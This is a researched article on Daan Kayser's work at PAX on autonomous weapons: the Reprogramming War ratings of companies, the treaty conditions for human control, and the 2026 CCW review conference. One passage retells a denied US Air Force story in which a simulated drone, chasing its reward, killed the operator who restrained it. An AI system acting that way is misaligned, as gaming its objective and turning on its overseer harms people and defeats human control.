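# Daan Kayser: career and work on autonomous weapons at the Dutch peace organisation PAX

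## Who is Daan Kayser, and what is on record about their career?

Daan Kayser is the project leader for autonomous weapons at PAX, a Dutch peace organisation. PAX's English-language web page on the subject, *Killer Robots*, lists Kayser, with this title, as the only contact. The author profile *Daan Kayser* in *Clingendael Spectator*, the magazine of the Dutch think tank Clingendael, gives the same title and places Kayser in PAX's Humanitarian Disarmament team, working mainly on autonomous weapons. Since 2017 Kayser has written, mostly with colleagues, about the positions of European governments, technology companies and the weapons themselves, and has argued in the Dutch press for limits on these weapons.

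Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon uses sensor data to detect and attack targets without a person approving each attack. It strikes when its sensor readings match a target profile, such as the heat and outline of a tank. With an ordinary armed drone, a distant operator picks the target and decides whether to fire. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly where and when it will attack, and the situation on the ground may change in the meantime. PAX's Dutch policy brief *Killer robots* (2016) gives the example of an enemy tank that is a lawful target when the weapon is launched but then moves into a populated area. Loitering munitions, armed drones that circle an area until they find a target and then destroy themselves in the attack, are among the weapons gaining autonomy in the war in Ukraine.

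Campaigners call autonomous weapons "killer robots". They want the law to require meaningful human control, which means that a person must understand, foresee and be able to limit what a weapon will attack, and that others must be able to hold that person accountable for it.

### How PAX came to the subject

PAX grew out of two older Dutch peace organisations, IKV and Pax Christi. They joined forces in 2006 and have worked under the name PAX since 2014, according to PAX's own history. The organisation works with local partners in conflict areas and campaigns against weapons that do unacceptable harm to people.

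PAX published its first report on autonomous weapons in 2011, when it was still called IKV Pax Christi. *Onbemand maakt onbemind* (roughly "unmanned makes unloved") set out ethical and legal concerns about armed drones and autonomous weapons. In 2012, representatives of seven non-governmental organisations met in New York and agreed to form a joint campaign, according to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, launched in London in April 2013 with PAX as a co-founder.

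Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in May 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and PAX has taken part in those talks from the start. The CCW aims to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary or unjustifiable suffering or that strike civilians indiscriminately, according to PAX's *Stop Killer Robots* (2015). A 1995 CCW protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them, a precedent that the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots cited in *Time for international action on killer robots* (2014).

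But the CCW's member states decide by consensus, so a few can hold up the rest. When their Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, they still had not decided whether to begin negotiating binding rules, the Asser Institute noted in *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026). The institute added that autonomous drones had already killed people, probably for the first time two years earlier, when a swarm of ten hit a field near Bakhmut in Ukraine.

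Kayser's name is missing from the early part of this history, when Miriam Struyk spoke for PAX. At a side event during the first CCW talks, Struyk told delegates that PAX saw the issue as primarily ethical (Struyk, 2014, *Side event Killer Robots at CCW, May 15 2014*). Ekelhof and Struyk (2014) wrote PAX's report on killer robots, *Deadly Decisions*, which gives eight objections to them. Struyk is a co-founder of the campaign, according to the byline of *Killer Robots*, an article by Struyk and Ekelhof. Nobody appears to have described Kayser as one. Struyk was still the contact in PAX's policy paper of June 2015, as programme director for security and disarmament, and in the brief of April 2016, as *programmaleider* (programme leader) for killer robots.

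### From 2017 to 2023

Kayser's first recorded work at PAX is the October 2017 report *Keeping Control* (Kayser and Denk, 2017), which compared European states' positions on lethal autonomous weapons. PAX sent those states written questions for the report. Such work takes time, so Kayser had probably been at PAX for a while before the report came out. Neither PAX nor Clingendael Spectator gives Kayser's education, the year Kayser joined PAX or their reasons for taking up the work.

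The report was new when Kayser took it to the UN. On 13 November 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts, the formal body that CCW states had set up the year before to replace their informal talks, opened its first meeting in Geneva. A lack of money had forced the states to cancel a session planned for August, and they had not held substantive talks since April 2016. Over lunch on the opening day, the coalition held a briefing for delegates titled "Rationale for Banning Fully Autonomous Weapons". *The urgent need to retain human control of weapon systems*, published in a newsletter for people following the talks, includes the programme and an editorial by the coalition's coordinator, Mary Wareham.

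The newsletter's programme lists Kayser as one of four speakers. The others were Denise Garcia of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Ara Marcen Naval of Amnesty International and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that works on harm from weapons. Toby Walsh, a professor at the University of New South Wales, was due to introduce them, and Wareham was due to moderate. Each organisation brought a new publication. PAX's topic was the positions of European states and the need for meaningful human control, which is the subject of *Keeping Control*. The newsletter came out the same day, so the programme is evidence of what the organisers planned. It doesn't record what Kayser told the delegates or how they responded.

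PAX released a second report that week, *Where to draw the line* (Slijper, 2017), on weapons in which selecting and attacking targets was becoming automatic. Frank Slijper thanked Kayser and Struyk for their input. He is PAX's project leader for the arms trade, according to *AI on the battlefield, an intelligent idea?*, an event notice from KIVI, the Dutch engineers' institute. So in 2017 Kayser covered governments and Slijper covered the weapons. This division continued the next year, when Kayser and Beck (2018) updated the comparison of European positions in *Crunch Time*.

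In 2019 Kayser's work moved towards industry. PAX published *Don't be Evil*, a survey of technology companies, and on 25 September Kayser addressed the same question for a wider readership in an opinion piece for Clingendael Spectator, also titled *Don't Be Evil* (2019). *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), a further report, on arms manufacturers, followed in November. Kayser's colleague Slijper is its sole author, but Kayser is one of three people thanked in it and is the contact for questions about "this project", which suggests that Kayser was coordinating the work.

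The earliest document to give Kayser's job title is PAX's Dutch policy brief *Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is* ("Why a treaty on autonomous weapons is necessary"). The brief is undated but can be dated to 2021 because it cites an opinion poll from that year and refers to the CCW review conference at the end of the year as upcoming. It lists Kayser as the contact, with the title *projectleider autonome wapens* (project leader, autonomous weapons). Struyk had been a *programmaleider* (programme leader) five years earlier. Because the titles differ, Kayser may not have taken over Struyk's post, and could have become project leader at any time before the brief.

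Also in 2021, Kayser wrote a paper on ten weapon systems for Automated Decision Research, the coalition's research and monitoring team. PAX lists the paper among its own reports as well. On 1 October that year, Kayser discussed killer robots with the security analyst Rob de Wijk on *Dit is de Dag*, a programme on the Dutch station NPO Radio 1. De Wijk expected countries to use such weapons and end up in an arms race, above all because autonomous systems can spare a country's own people. *Hoe realistisch is een verbod op killerrobots* (2021), a notice from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), reports this and quotes De Wijk but not Kayser.

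On 5 October 2022 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* ran an opinion piece by Kayser and Jip van Dort, and that afternoon two committees of the Dutch lower house debated autonomous weapons with the ministers of defence and foreign affairs. Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022) records that Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party quoted the article's warning that armies keep adding autonomy to their weapons and that governments must hurry to set limits while they can. Van Dijk agreed with all of it and asked the government to respond. The MP also raised its point that a single country could veto a treaty in the CCW, and asked whether the Netherlands should then start something outside it. Van Dijk was a sympathetic reader, though, and told the committee that Van Dort had worked for the Socialist Party before moving to PAX.

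*Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report on technical trends in autonomy, came out in October 2023, again with Kayser as the contact. PAX still features it on its page about killer robots, next to the survey of technology companies.

### PAX and Kayser within the coalition

Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of organisations, and employees of its members have often done its work. In May 2014 it had 51 members in two dozen countries. A nine-member steering committee led it, consisting of five international organisations and four, including PAX, that were national but worked internationally. The coalition has since passed 300 members. The committee, which Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* calls its "principal leadership and decision-making body", now has twelve seats, and PAX still holds one. Committee members help decide the coalition's course and also do research and lobbying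 under their own names, as PAX did with *Keeping Control*.

Human Rights Watch, a US-based rights organisation, coordinated the Stop Killer Robots coalition from 2012 to 2021, and the coalition's first full-time employee, Isabelle Jones, started only in June 2018, according to the staff list in Stop Killer Robots' *Our team*. The coalition therefore had no full-time staff of its own when Kayser was due to speak in Geneva in 2017. All four speakers on the programme came from member organisations, including Kayser from PAX.

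The coalition now has an executive director, a head of policy and its own researchers. Kayser is not on the staff list saved in August 2026, either in the main team or under Automated Decision Research. Kayser could have worked there earlier, but the simplest explanation is that Kayser wrote the 2021 paper as an outside author from a member organisation.

Whether Kayser has ever sat on the steering committee is unknown, because the seats belong to organisations and the coalition does not name the person who fills PAX's. In April 2024, Stop Killer Robots, PAX and the Austrian Red Cross were partners in a civil society forum in Vienna, held just before a conference on autonomous weapons that 144 states attended. The coalition's account of the forum mentions no one from PAX by name, so Kayser cannot be credited with work on it. Kayser can be credited with a place on the 2017 panel and with the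 paper on ten weapon systems.

### Kayser's present role

The best evidence that Kayser still leads the project is PAX's undated page on killer robots. Copies saved in July 2024 and March 2026 both name Kayser as project leader and contact. Undated staff details are weak evidence by themselves, since they can stay online after someone leaves the job. But the later copy has a new passage on a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024, setting up consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, so PAX revised the page after that vote and kept Kayser's name on it. Kayser very probably still held the post at the start of 2025, and there is no sign that they had left it by March 2026.

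On 3 September 2025, Roos Boer, also of PAX, delivered the coalition's statement to the CCW's expert group in Geneva on the elements of human control that a treaty should contain. PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death* (2025) calls Boer an employee and gives no further title. Boer's delivery of the statement is no evidence that Kayser had left the post, since it was made for the whole coalition and PAX has put forward different people on this subject since 2014.

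## What did Kayser and colleagues find about technology companies?

In August 2019 PAX reported that only seven of fifty technology companies had clearly committed to keeping their products out of autonomous weapons. Google was among the seven, and PAX cited its policy as an example for the others. Google dropped that policy in February 2025.

### The Reprogramming War reports

*Don't be evil?*, the survey of technology companies, was the second of four reports in Reprogramming War, a project in which PAX tried to persuade companies and researchers not to help develop autonomous weapons. Each report covered one group that might contribute to their development. The first, *State of AI* (Slijper, Beck and Kayser, 2019), was on seven countries with major military AI programmes. The third, Slijper's *Slippery Slope*, was on arms producers, and the fourth, *Conflicted intelligence* (Beck, Beenes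 and Kayser, 2020), was on universities.

The table shows who wrote each report and whom its authors thanked. The details come from each report's colophon (its page of publication details), except for the name of the survey's lead author, which comes from PAX's press release *Google and IBM aren’t building lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

| Report | Group covered | Authors | Thanked |
|---|---|---|---|
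| *State of AI*, April 2019 | States | Frank Slijper, Alice Beck, Daan Kayser | Nobody |
| *Don't be evil?*, August 2019 | Technology companies | Frank Slijper as lead author, according to PAX | Not in the release |
| *Slippery Slope*, November 2019 | Arms producers | Frank Slijper | Alice Beck, Maaike Beenes, Daan Kayser |
| *Conflicted intelligence*, February 2020 | Universities | Alice Beck, Maaike Beenes, Daan Kayser | Frank Slijper |

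Slijper contributed to all four. Kayser co-wrote two and helped with a third, and the survey's press release quotes Kayser. Beck was PAX's project officer for autonomous weapons, according to Beck's author page at Clingendael Spectator.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, called Kayser the lead author of *State of AI*. But the colophon lists Slijper first, and the names are not in alphabetical order, so Slijper was more likely the lead author. The two also helped each other outside the series. Slijper thanked Kayser in 2017, and Kayser and Pletsch thanked Slijper in 2023.

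PAX began studying technology companies because armed forces were turning to them for expertise. According to Slijper and colleagues, the Pentagon recognised that technology companies and research institutes had much of the expertise in AI. It had opened an office in 2015 to work with Silicon Valley, and in September 2018 it promised two billion dollars over five years for AI research. One programme aimed to send swarms of 250 or more drones and ground robots on missions in cities, and its developers included universities and start-ups.

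The researchers used only public information. They described what manufacturers said about a system's autonomy but declined to judge how much control people really had over it, because some technical details were secret. A company's published policy was easier to check.

### How PAX rated fifty companies

For the survey, PAX picked fifty companies from twelve countries, ranging from the largest technology firms to makers of chips, recognition software, drones and ground robots. PAX sent each company a short questionnaire about its activities and its policy on lethal autonomous weapons, and added its own research. Some companies answered and some declined, as Klare (2019) noted in *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons*, an article for the Arms Control Association.

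PAX then put three questions to the evidence on each company:

1. Does it develop technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons?
2. Does it work on relevant military projects?
3. Has it committed itself to not contributing to such weapons?

PAX rated a company "high concern" if it had relevant technology and military projects but had made no commitment. A "best practice" rating required a clear commitment. PAX rated 21 companies "high concern", seven "best practice" and the other 22 "medium concern". According to Klare, the last group included Apple, Facebook and IBM. PAX named IBM and Google in its own headline as companies that were not building these weapons, so a denial was apparently not enough for the top rating.

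Kayser and colleagues rated Amazon high concern. It worked on recognition software, drones and cloud computing, which met the first criterion. It was also bidding for JEDI, a $10 billion contract to supply the Defense Department with cloud computing, from headquarters down to soldiers in the field. The official managing JEDI had said its purpose was to make the department more lethal. Amazon had made no commitment on autonomous weapons. They rated Microsoft, the other bidder, high concern for the same reasons.

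Google had relevant technology and had recently worked on a military project, Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to interpret drone video. After Google's involvement became known in 2018, employees protested in an open letter, and the company decided not to renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. Google told PAX that it had since set up a formal review of new projects, products and deals, and had completed more than a hundred reviews. It had also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI.

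Maven continued after Google left. Slijper and colleagues reported that Amazon, Microsoft and a smaller company, Clarifai, were still working on it in April 2019. Google's employees had changed what their own company did, but the Pentagon could get similar help from other companies.

The Canadian company AerialX was much closer to making an autonomous weapon. Its DroneBullet is a small drone, shaped like a miniature missile, that destroys other drones by flying into them. It can reach 200 kilometres an hour and stay in the air for ten minutes. A camera and recognition software let it identify, track and attack anything in an approved set of targets, called a target profile, without further instructions. In 2019 the profile contained only drones. With a different profile, it could attack something else, and AerialX was already adapting it into a loitering munition with a warhead. The company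 did not reply to PAX's requests to state its position.

### What Kayser wanted companies to do

Kayser argued for company policies in the September 2019 article for Clingendael Spectator. The magazine lists the article on both his and Beck's author pages, so they probably wrote it together.

Their argument starts from dual-use technology, which a company may develop for civilian customers and an army may later want. Microsoft designed its HoloLens goggles, which lay digital images over the wearer's view, for technicians, doctors and gamers. In November 2018 news came out that Microsoft had won a $480 million contract to supply the US military with 100,000 headsets for training and combat. HoloLens is not an autonomous weapon, and the article presented it only as an example of how far a product can move from its original use.

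The article did not object to all military uses of AI. Automatic take-off, landing, navigation and refuelling were not necessarily a problem. The danger lay in software that selects and attacks targets, and in a gradual loss of human control as armies automate one function after another. Companies that supply single components may not notice when they are contributing to such a weapon. The article therefore recommended four measures:

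- a public commitment not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons
- an ethics committee to assess each new project, and an assessment of what all the company's technology could be used for
- a clause in contracts, above all with defence ministries and arms producers, that forbids use in these weapons
- informed employees who are free to discuss their concerns

Some companies already did parts of this. VisionLabs, a Russian maker of recognition software, told PAX that its contracts prohibited military use and that it monitored what its partners built. Monitoring matters because a contract clause has little effect if the seller doesn't know how the customer uses the product.

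Employee protests have had mixed results. Informed employees can object to a military contract, but management decides whether to pursue it. Google gave up Maven after its staff protested. Microsoft's staff wrote open letters against the HoloLens contract and the JEDI bid, but the company was still bidding for JEDI when the article appeared.

### What a "high concern" rating shows

PAX could rate a company "high concern" because it sold cloud computing to the Pentagon and had no policy on autonomous weapons. None of PAX's three questions was about whether a company was building such a weapon. Amazon's rating was therefore evidence that it had relevant technology, did business with the military and lacked a commitment on these weapons, but not that it was making them.

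Much of the press coverage lost this distinction. A story from the news agency AFP in the Times of Israel, *Amazon, Microsoft, Intel ‘putting world at risk of killer AI’*, opened by stating that the three companies were putting the world at risk "through killer robot development". PAX had written only that such companies "might" be doing so. But PAX had encouraged the stronger reading. In its press release, Slijper asked why Amazon and Microsoft were not denying that they were currently developing these weapons, treating their silence as grounds for suspicion. Kayser was more careful in the same release, saying that companies' technology could contribute to autonomous weapons unless the companies took measures.

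PAX had reasons to count silence against a company. Outsiders rarely see military contracts in full, so they cannot tell what work a company would refuse unless it tells them. Its own staff may not know either, and without a rule they have little basis for refusing when a customer asks for another automated function. There was also no treaty to set a limit for everyone, which Klare argued puts more of the burden on technology company executives.

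These are good reasons to want a policy, but they make the rating depend partly on how willing a company was to answer. This is clearest in the companion survey of fifty arms producers. In its key to the ratings, Slijper classed a producer working on relevant weapons technology as medium concern if it explained how people stayed in control, and as high concern if it gave no meaningful answer. Two companies with similar weapons could get different ratings because only one replied.

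Not every reply was informative. ST Engineering, an arms producer in Singapore, answered that it complied with Singapore's laws, UN sanctions and the treaties Singapore had joined. No treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons, so the answer did not make clear what the company would refuse to build.

### Arms producers and universities

Slijper rated thirty of the fifty arms producers high concern, sixteen medium concern and four best practice. The thirty included Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Raytheon, as well as state-owned companies in China and Russia. These figures are not directly comparable with those for technology companies, because the second question was whether a producer worked on increasingly autonomous weapons, not just on relevant military projects. A high-concern rating is therefore stronger evidence of work on such weapons for an arms producer than for a technology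 company such as a cloud provider.

Slijper was most worried about loitering munitions. Israel Aerospace Industries advertised that its Mini Harpy could destroy a target within seconds of the target appearing. The weapon could stay in the air for two hours and had a range of 100 kilometres. The Turkish company STM was adding facial recognition to its Kargu drone and claimed that the drone could attack on its own once a user had entered the target's coordinates. This is less autonomy than the claim suggests, since the user has already chosen where the drone will strike. Facial recognition would add more autonomy if the drone used it to choose a person to attack.

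Beck and colleagues profiled universities but did not rate them. They began with the Korean Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), which in February 2018 announced a joint project with the arms producer Hanwha Systems to develop AI for weapons. Scientists called for a boycott, and KAIST responded by publicly promising not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Beck and colleagues took this as proof that scientists can help to prevent such weapons. But KAIST also said that it had never planned to build any, so the call for a boycott may not have changed its research.

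Beck and colleagues also described how much universities depended on military money. The Pentagon was the third-largest sponsor of academic research in the United States. Carnegie Mellon University reported spending $172 million of direct Pentagon funding in the year to June 2017, and it was working on the swarm programme described in *State of AI*. In Britain, a defence ministry laboratory had funded work on drones and autonomous systems at fourteen universities. Beck and colleagues asked universities to publish rules on which AI technology they would and would not develop, much as Kayser asked companies to do, but did not object to all military-funded work.

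### What became of the commitments

In February 2025, less than seven years after adopting its policy on weapons, Google rewrote its AI principles and removed it. The policy had not mentioned autonomy or human control. It referred to technologies for injuring people, so it might not have covered a system like the DroneBullet, which is built to destroy drones. It was the best-known commitment in the survey, but Google could withdraw it without anyone else's consent.

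PAX has since written another report on the subject with Privacy International, a British organisation that campaigns against surveillance. The report, which Privacy International summarises in *When algorithms go to war*, concludes that companies have abandoned their own ethical and legal limits, and that the technology and arms industries are merging. The summary lists no authors, so it does not show whether Kayser contributed.

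The report profiles many of the companies that PAX surveyed in 2019. It lists Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir, all once rated high concern, as military suppliers. It also lists IBM and Facebook's parent company, Meta, from the medium-concern group, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The 2019 ratings were therefore a poor guide to which companies would stay away from military work, but that was not quite what they measured, since a company can sell cloud computing to an army and still refuse to supply autonomous weapons.

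In 2019 PAX did not expect companies to solve the problem alone, and Slijper and colleagues wrote that states should take the lead with a ban. Alex Caccia, chief executive of the British drone maker Animal Dynamics, one of the best-practice companies, promised PAX that the company would not arm its products. According to PAX's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector*, Caccia thought it futile to try to halt the development of autonomy but called laws against its harmful uses urgent and necessary. PAX and Privacy International now want binding international rules for military AI, addressed to companies as well as states.

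## What rules does Kayser want for autonomous weapons?

Kayser wants a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict how armies use the rest. The ban would cover weapons that a person cannot meaningfully control and weapons that target people. The proposal came from discussions within PAX and Stop Killer Robots, and Kayser and Pletsch set it out in *Increasing complexity* in October 2023.

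### Why older weapons caused less concern

Navies already use guns, such as the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, that detect incoming projectiles and shoot them down without a person approving each shot. Kayser and Pletsch count them as early autonomous weapons but note that they have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer ones. Because the gun has a fixed position, the operator knows roughly where it will fire. The operator is also close by, even on a moving ship, and can adjust the gun or switch it off when circumstances change. Its target profile covers only projectiles in the sky, so the operator is likely to understand what will trigger it.

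Landmines are an exception. A mine stays where soldiers put it and has a very simple target profile, such as any weight over ten kilograms, yet mines have caused serious humanitarian problems. Nobody is there to see who steps on one, and the simple profile offers little protection because many things match it, including a child who weighs enough.

### How newer weapons differ

Newer weapons move around more, which makes it harder to predict where and when they will attack. They may also use AI that has learned from examples what a target looks like. Often nobody, including the designers, can tell which features this "black box" AI relies on. Kayser and Pletsch give the example of software meant to tell huskies from wolves. It had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. A weapon with the same fault might pass its tests and then attack the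 wrong thing in different surroundings.

Target recognition has also become more complicated. Older systems looked for one kind of target, while newer ones may recognise many kinds and combine data from several sensors. This can make recognition more accurate, but the user may no longer know which sensor readings will trigger an attack. Enemies will also try to fool the software. In one test, marines escaped detection by hiding in boxes or doing somersaults.

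Swarms are also hard to supervise because they contain so many machines. In a US military exercise, dozens of drones and tank-like robots searched for terrorists supposedly hiding among buildings. No operator could watch them all closely, so they had instructions to find and kill enemies by themselves when necessary. An error in one drone can also spread to the others.

Kayser (2021), in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, examined ten weapon systems from six countries. Most still left the decision to attack to a person, but some were already close to attacking without human control. One example was STM's Kargu, a drone whose operator can approve or abort an attack from a portable control station. STM said that a human should be involved for ethical reasons, but Kayser pointed out that this did not make an autonomous attack technically impossible. The drone's listed range was 15 kilometres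 and its communication range only five to ten, so it could apparently fly beyond its operator's reach.

A UN report on Libya, which Kayser quoted, described Kargus there as programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". This is evidence of how they were set up, but it does not establish that a Kargu found and killed a person on its own, because an attack on coordinates that a user had entered would not need a connection either.

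Kayser expected human control to shrink gradually, as he had in the 2019 article on technology companies. Kayser and Pletsch later warned that manufacturers could easily remove the human approval that most loitering munitions still seemed to require. This is a good reason to agree on rules before manufacturers remove it.

### A drone story that the Air Force denied

Kayser and Pletsch open their chapter on AI with a much weaker example. A US Air Force official had described a simulated test in which a drone earned rewards for destroying air defences. The operator sometimes told it to spare a target, so the drone killed the operator. After the story spread, the Air Force denied that the test had taken place. Kayser and Pletsch report the denial but write that what matters is that it "could have happened".

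As a thought experiment, the story illustrates how a badly chosen reward can lead to unwanted behaviour. But because the test never happened, the story is not evidence that such behaviour could occur, or of how likely it is. Four pages later, Kayser and Pletsch use the story again as an example of an AI system reaching its goal in an unintended way, but they leave out the denial, so anyone who started reading there would think the test was real.

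Their argument does not depend on it. The husky software and the Uber test car are better examples. The car hit a pedestrian because its developers had not accounted for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

### What the treaty would require

The proposal starts from the law of war, which places duties on people, not machines. Whoever plans or carries out an attack must distinguish civilians from combatants and judge whether the harm to civilians would be proportionate. Kayser and Pletsch conclude that the user of an autonomous weapon must be able to predict what an attack will do, and to explain it afterwards so that others can hold them accountable. "User" is their shorthand for everyone involved, including commanders, intelligence officers and legal advisers.

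They set three conditions for this:

1. **The user must understand how the weapon works, above all what will trigger an attack.** A driver need not understand the engine but must know what the pedals do, and the same goes for a weapon.
2. **The user must know the context.** This includes whether civilians, civilian buildings or enemy units are present, and which objects there might set the weapon off.
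3. **The user must be able to limit the weapon.** They must be able to restrict how long it operates, over what area and against which types of target, tightly enough to predict the effects.

The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that make it impossible to meet these conditions. It would allow other autonomous weapons only if the user met the conditions.

The table is an illustration that compares a ship's Phalanx with an imagined loitering munition that searches for tanks for two hours using learned target recognition. Kayser and Pletsch do not assess particular weapons in this way themselves.

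| Condition | Phalanx on a ship | Roaming loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the trigger | The crew know that it fires at objects approaching through the air | The user knows that it should attack tanks, but not which features it looks for |
| Knowing the context | The crew are on the spot and can check for other aircraft | The user may know the area at launch, but civilians can arrive later |
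| Limiting the attack | The crew can switch it on only when they expect an attack | The user can set a time and an area, but cannot be sure that it will attack only tanks |

The Phalanx would probably be legal, though a crew that left it on near civilian air traffic could still break the rules. The loitering munition would probably be illegal in this form. Limiting its flight to ten minutes over an empty area would help the user understand the context in which it might strike, but the user would still not know what the software identifies as a tank. A munition that homes in on the signal of an air defence radar is more likely to be legal, because few other things give off that signal.

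Kayser and Pletsch would ban black-box systems that "cannot be sufficiently understood", but do not define "sufficiently". Such systems are now common in target recognition, so a strict reading would rule out many new weapons and a loose one very few. An army could argue that its operators understood a machine-learning system well enough because thousands of test flights had taught them what it would do, even if nobody could explain how it worked. The best argument for a strict reading is that tests are a poor guide to a battlefield, where conditions keep changing and the enemy is trying to deceive the software.

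Kayser and Pletsch also suggest more detailed rules, many of them as options. The software should not learn during a mission or change the limits the user has set. Target profiles should be narrow, and could cover only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Users should be able to cap the number of drones in a swarm and the number of targets it attacks, because each target may need its own legal judgement. The treaty should ban swarms whose collective behaviour remains unpredictable.

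### Why weapons should not target people

The ban on targeting people would apply even if a user could control the weapon well. Kayser and Pletsch argue that it violates human dignity to attack people because they match a simplified profile, without a human making the moral choice. They also point to bias. In a study of facial recognition, error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, against 0.8 per cent for white men. A person's legal status can also change quickly. A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, but may look much the same to a sensor.

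The argument from legal status is the most convincing of these, because better software could reduce bias and the appeal to dignity also applies to weapons the treaty would allow. A weapon that recognises tanks kills the people inside them without anyone making a moral choice about each person, yet the treaty would allow it because the target profile describes a tank. Legal status does distinguish the two cases, since a tank is a military object whatever its crew are doing, while a person who is fighting may become protected a minute later.

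### From a ban to regulation

The coalition used to ask for something simpler, a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". This was the subject of its 2017 briefing in Geneva, at which Kayser was due to speak. But "fully autonomous" is hard to define. The Dutch government used the term for a weapon that learns, makes its own rules of behaviour and escapes human control. PAX objected in its 2021 brief, for which Kayser was the contact, that no country or army would want such a weapon. A ban on it would leave armies free to use many others.

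The newer proposal covers every weapon that selects and attacks targets based on sensor data, so the definition of "fully" autonomous matters less. It could still allow weapons such as the Phalanx. But the same weapon can be legal with one set of limits and illegal with another, which makes violations harder to detect than under a complete ban.

The Dutch government held that existing law was enough. PAX replied that states disagreed about how much human control the law required, and that the law of war governs the use of weapons but not their development or production in peacetime. It also argued that landmines and cluster munitions should already have been illegal under existing law, because they strike civilians and fighters alike. States still used them for decades, until treaties explicitly banned them.

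### Would states give up the advantage?

In its 2021 brief, PAX responds to the argument that states will use autonomous weapons anyway, to spare their own soldiers. Rob de Wijk made this argument on the radio that year, according to HCSS.

PAX agreed that an arms race was likely without rules, and saw this as a reason for a treaty. It argued that any military advantage would be temporary, because the weapons would spread and others could use them against Dutch soldiers and civilians. It also argued that an army could get the benefits of autonomy while keeping meaningful human control. From experience with landmines and cluster munitions, PAX believed that a treaty would influence even states that refused to sign it.

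The point about human control is stronger than it first appears, because Kayser's rules do not require a person to approve every attack. Such a requirement would make a drone useless once jamming cut the link to its operator, and jamming is a major reason for adding autonomy. His rules would allow a munition to find and attack tanks without a connection if the user understood its target profile and had set tight enough limits before launch. Using such munitions would also spare soldiers. An army would still have to give up weapons that find and attack enemy infantry, and De Wijk could fairly doubt that it would do so while its opponent kept them. PAX gave no evidence of how much a treaty restrains states outside it.

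### Killings in Ukraine and the enforcement gap

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that the drone swarm near Bakhmut killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The user had therefore limited the area, but this alone would not satisfy Kayser's conditions, which also cover the types of target. If the target profile included people, the proposed treaty would have banned the weapon outright.

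In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. Investigators found that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. The chip alone would have proved little. When Ukrainian forces captured a Russian Lancet drone with an Nvidia processor in 2023, an AI scientist told Kayser and Pletsch that the processor could be used for recognising targets or just as well for navigation.

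Castellanos-Jankiewicz uses the July attack to argue that rules about human control leave an enforcement gap. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, but the operators had chosen a category of target, not a specific victim. Once jamming cuts the connection, only what they did before launch can count against them, and it may be impossible to establish what the drone detected. A commander could therefore escape prosecution for deaths that nobody foresaw. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them.

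Kayser's proposal would close part of this gap. If the user could not predict or explain what a drone would do while out of contact, using it would break the treaty, regardless of whom it killed or what the operators intended. The optional rule about military objects would also have prohibited the July attack, since propane tanks at a petrol station are not military by nature. But a state's breach of the treaty does not in itself make a commander a criminal, and Kayser and Pletsch propose neither a new criminal offence nor liability for manufacturers. PAX suggested export controls and a group of international experts to check compliance, but the experts would still have to find out what limits a user had set on a drone that destroyed itself in the attack.

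### What the review conference decided

Such drones were not yet widely used when the CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026, according to activists in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States at the conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. They will instead "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, without committing to make it binding.

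Most of the states had wanted more, but the consensus rule was again the obstacle. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations, and halfway through the conference 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In 2023, Kayser and Pletsch had already put support at about 100 states.

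Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at around two in the morning the draft still proposed to negotiate an agreement "including prohibitions and restrictions", the two parts of the treaty Kayser wants. Russia reportedly objected to this phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three. Løvold, who writes for the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, also blames the United States for weakening the text earlier. But the objections Løvold reports from the last hours were Russia's, and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also names Russia as the country that blocked formal negotiations.

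Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically, ABC News reported. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's law and policy blog on 3 December, calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Kayser and Pletsch had proposed the same ban three years earlier.

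Løvold concluded that states that want binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. PAX had similarly advised the Dutch government in 2021 to start another process with like-minded countries if the CCW could not deliver a treaty.
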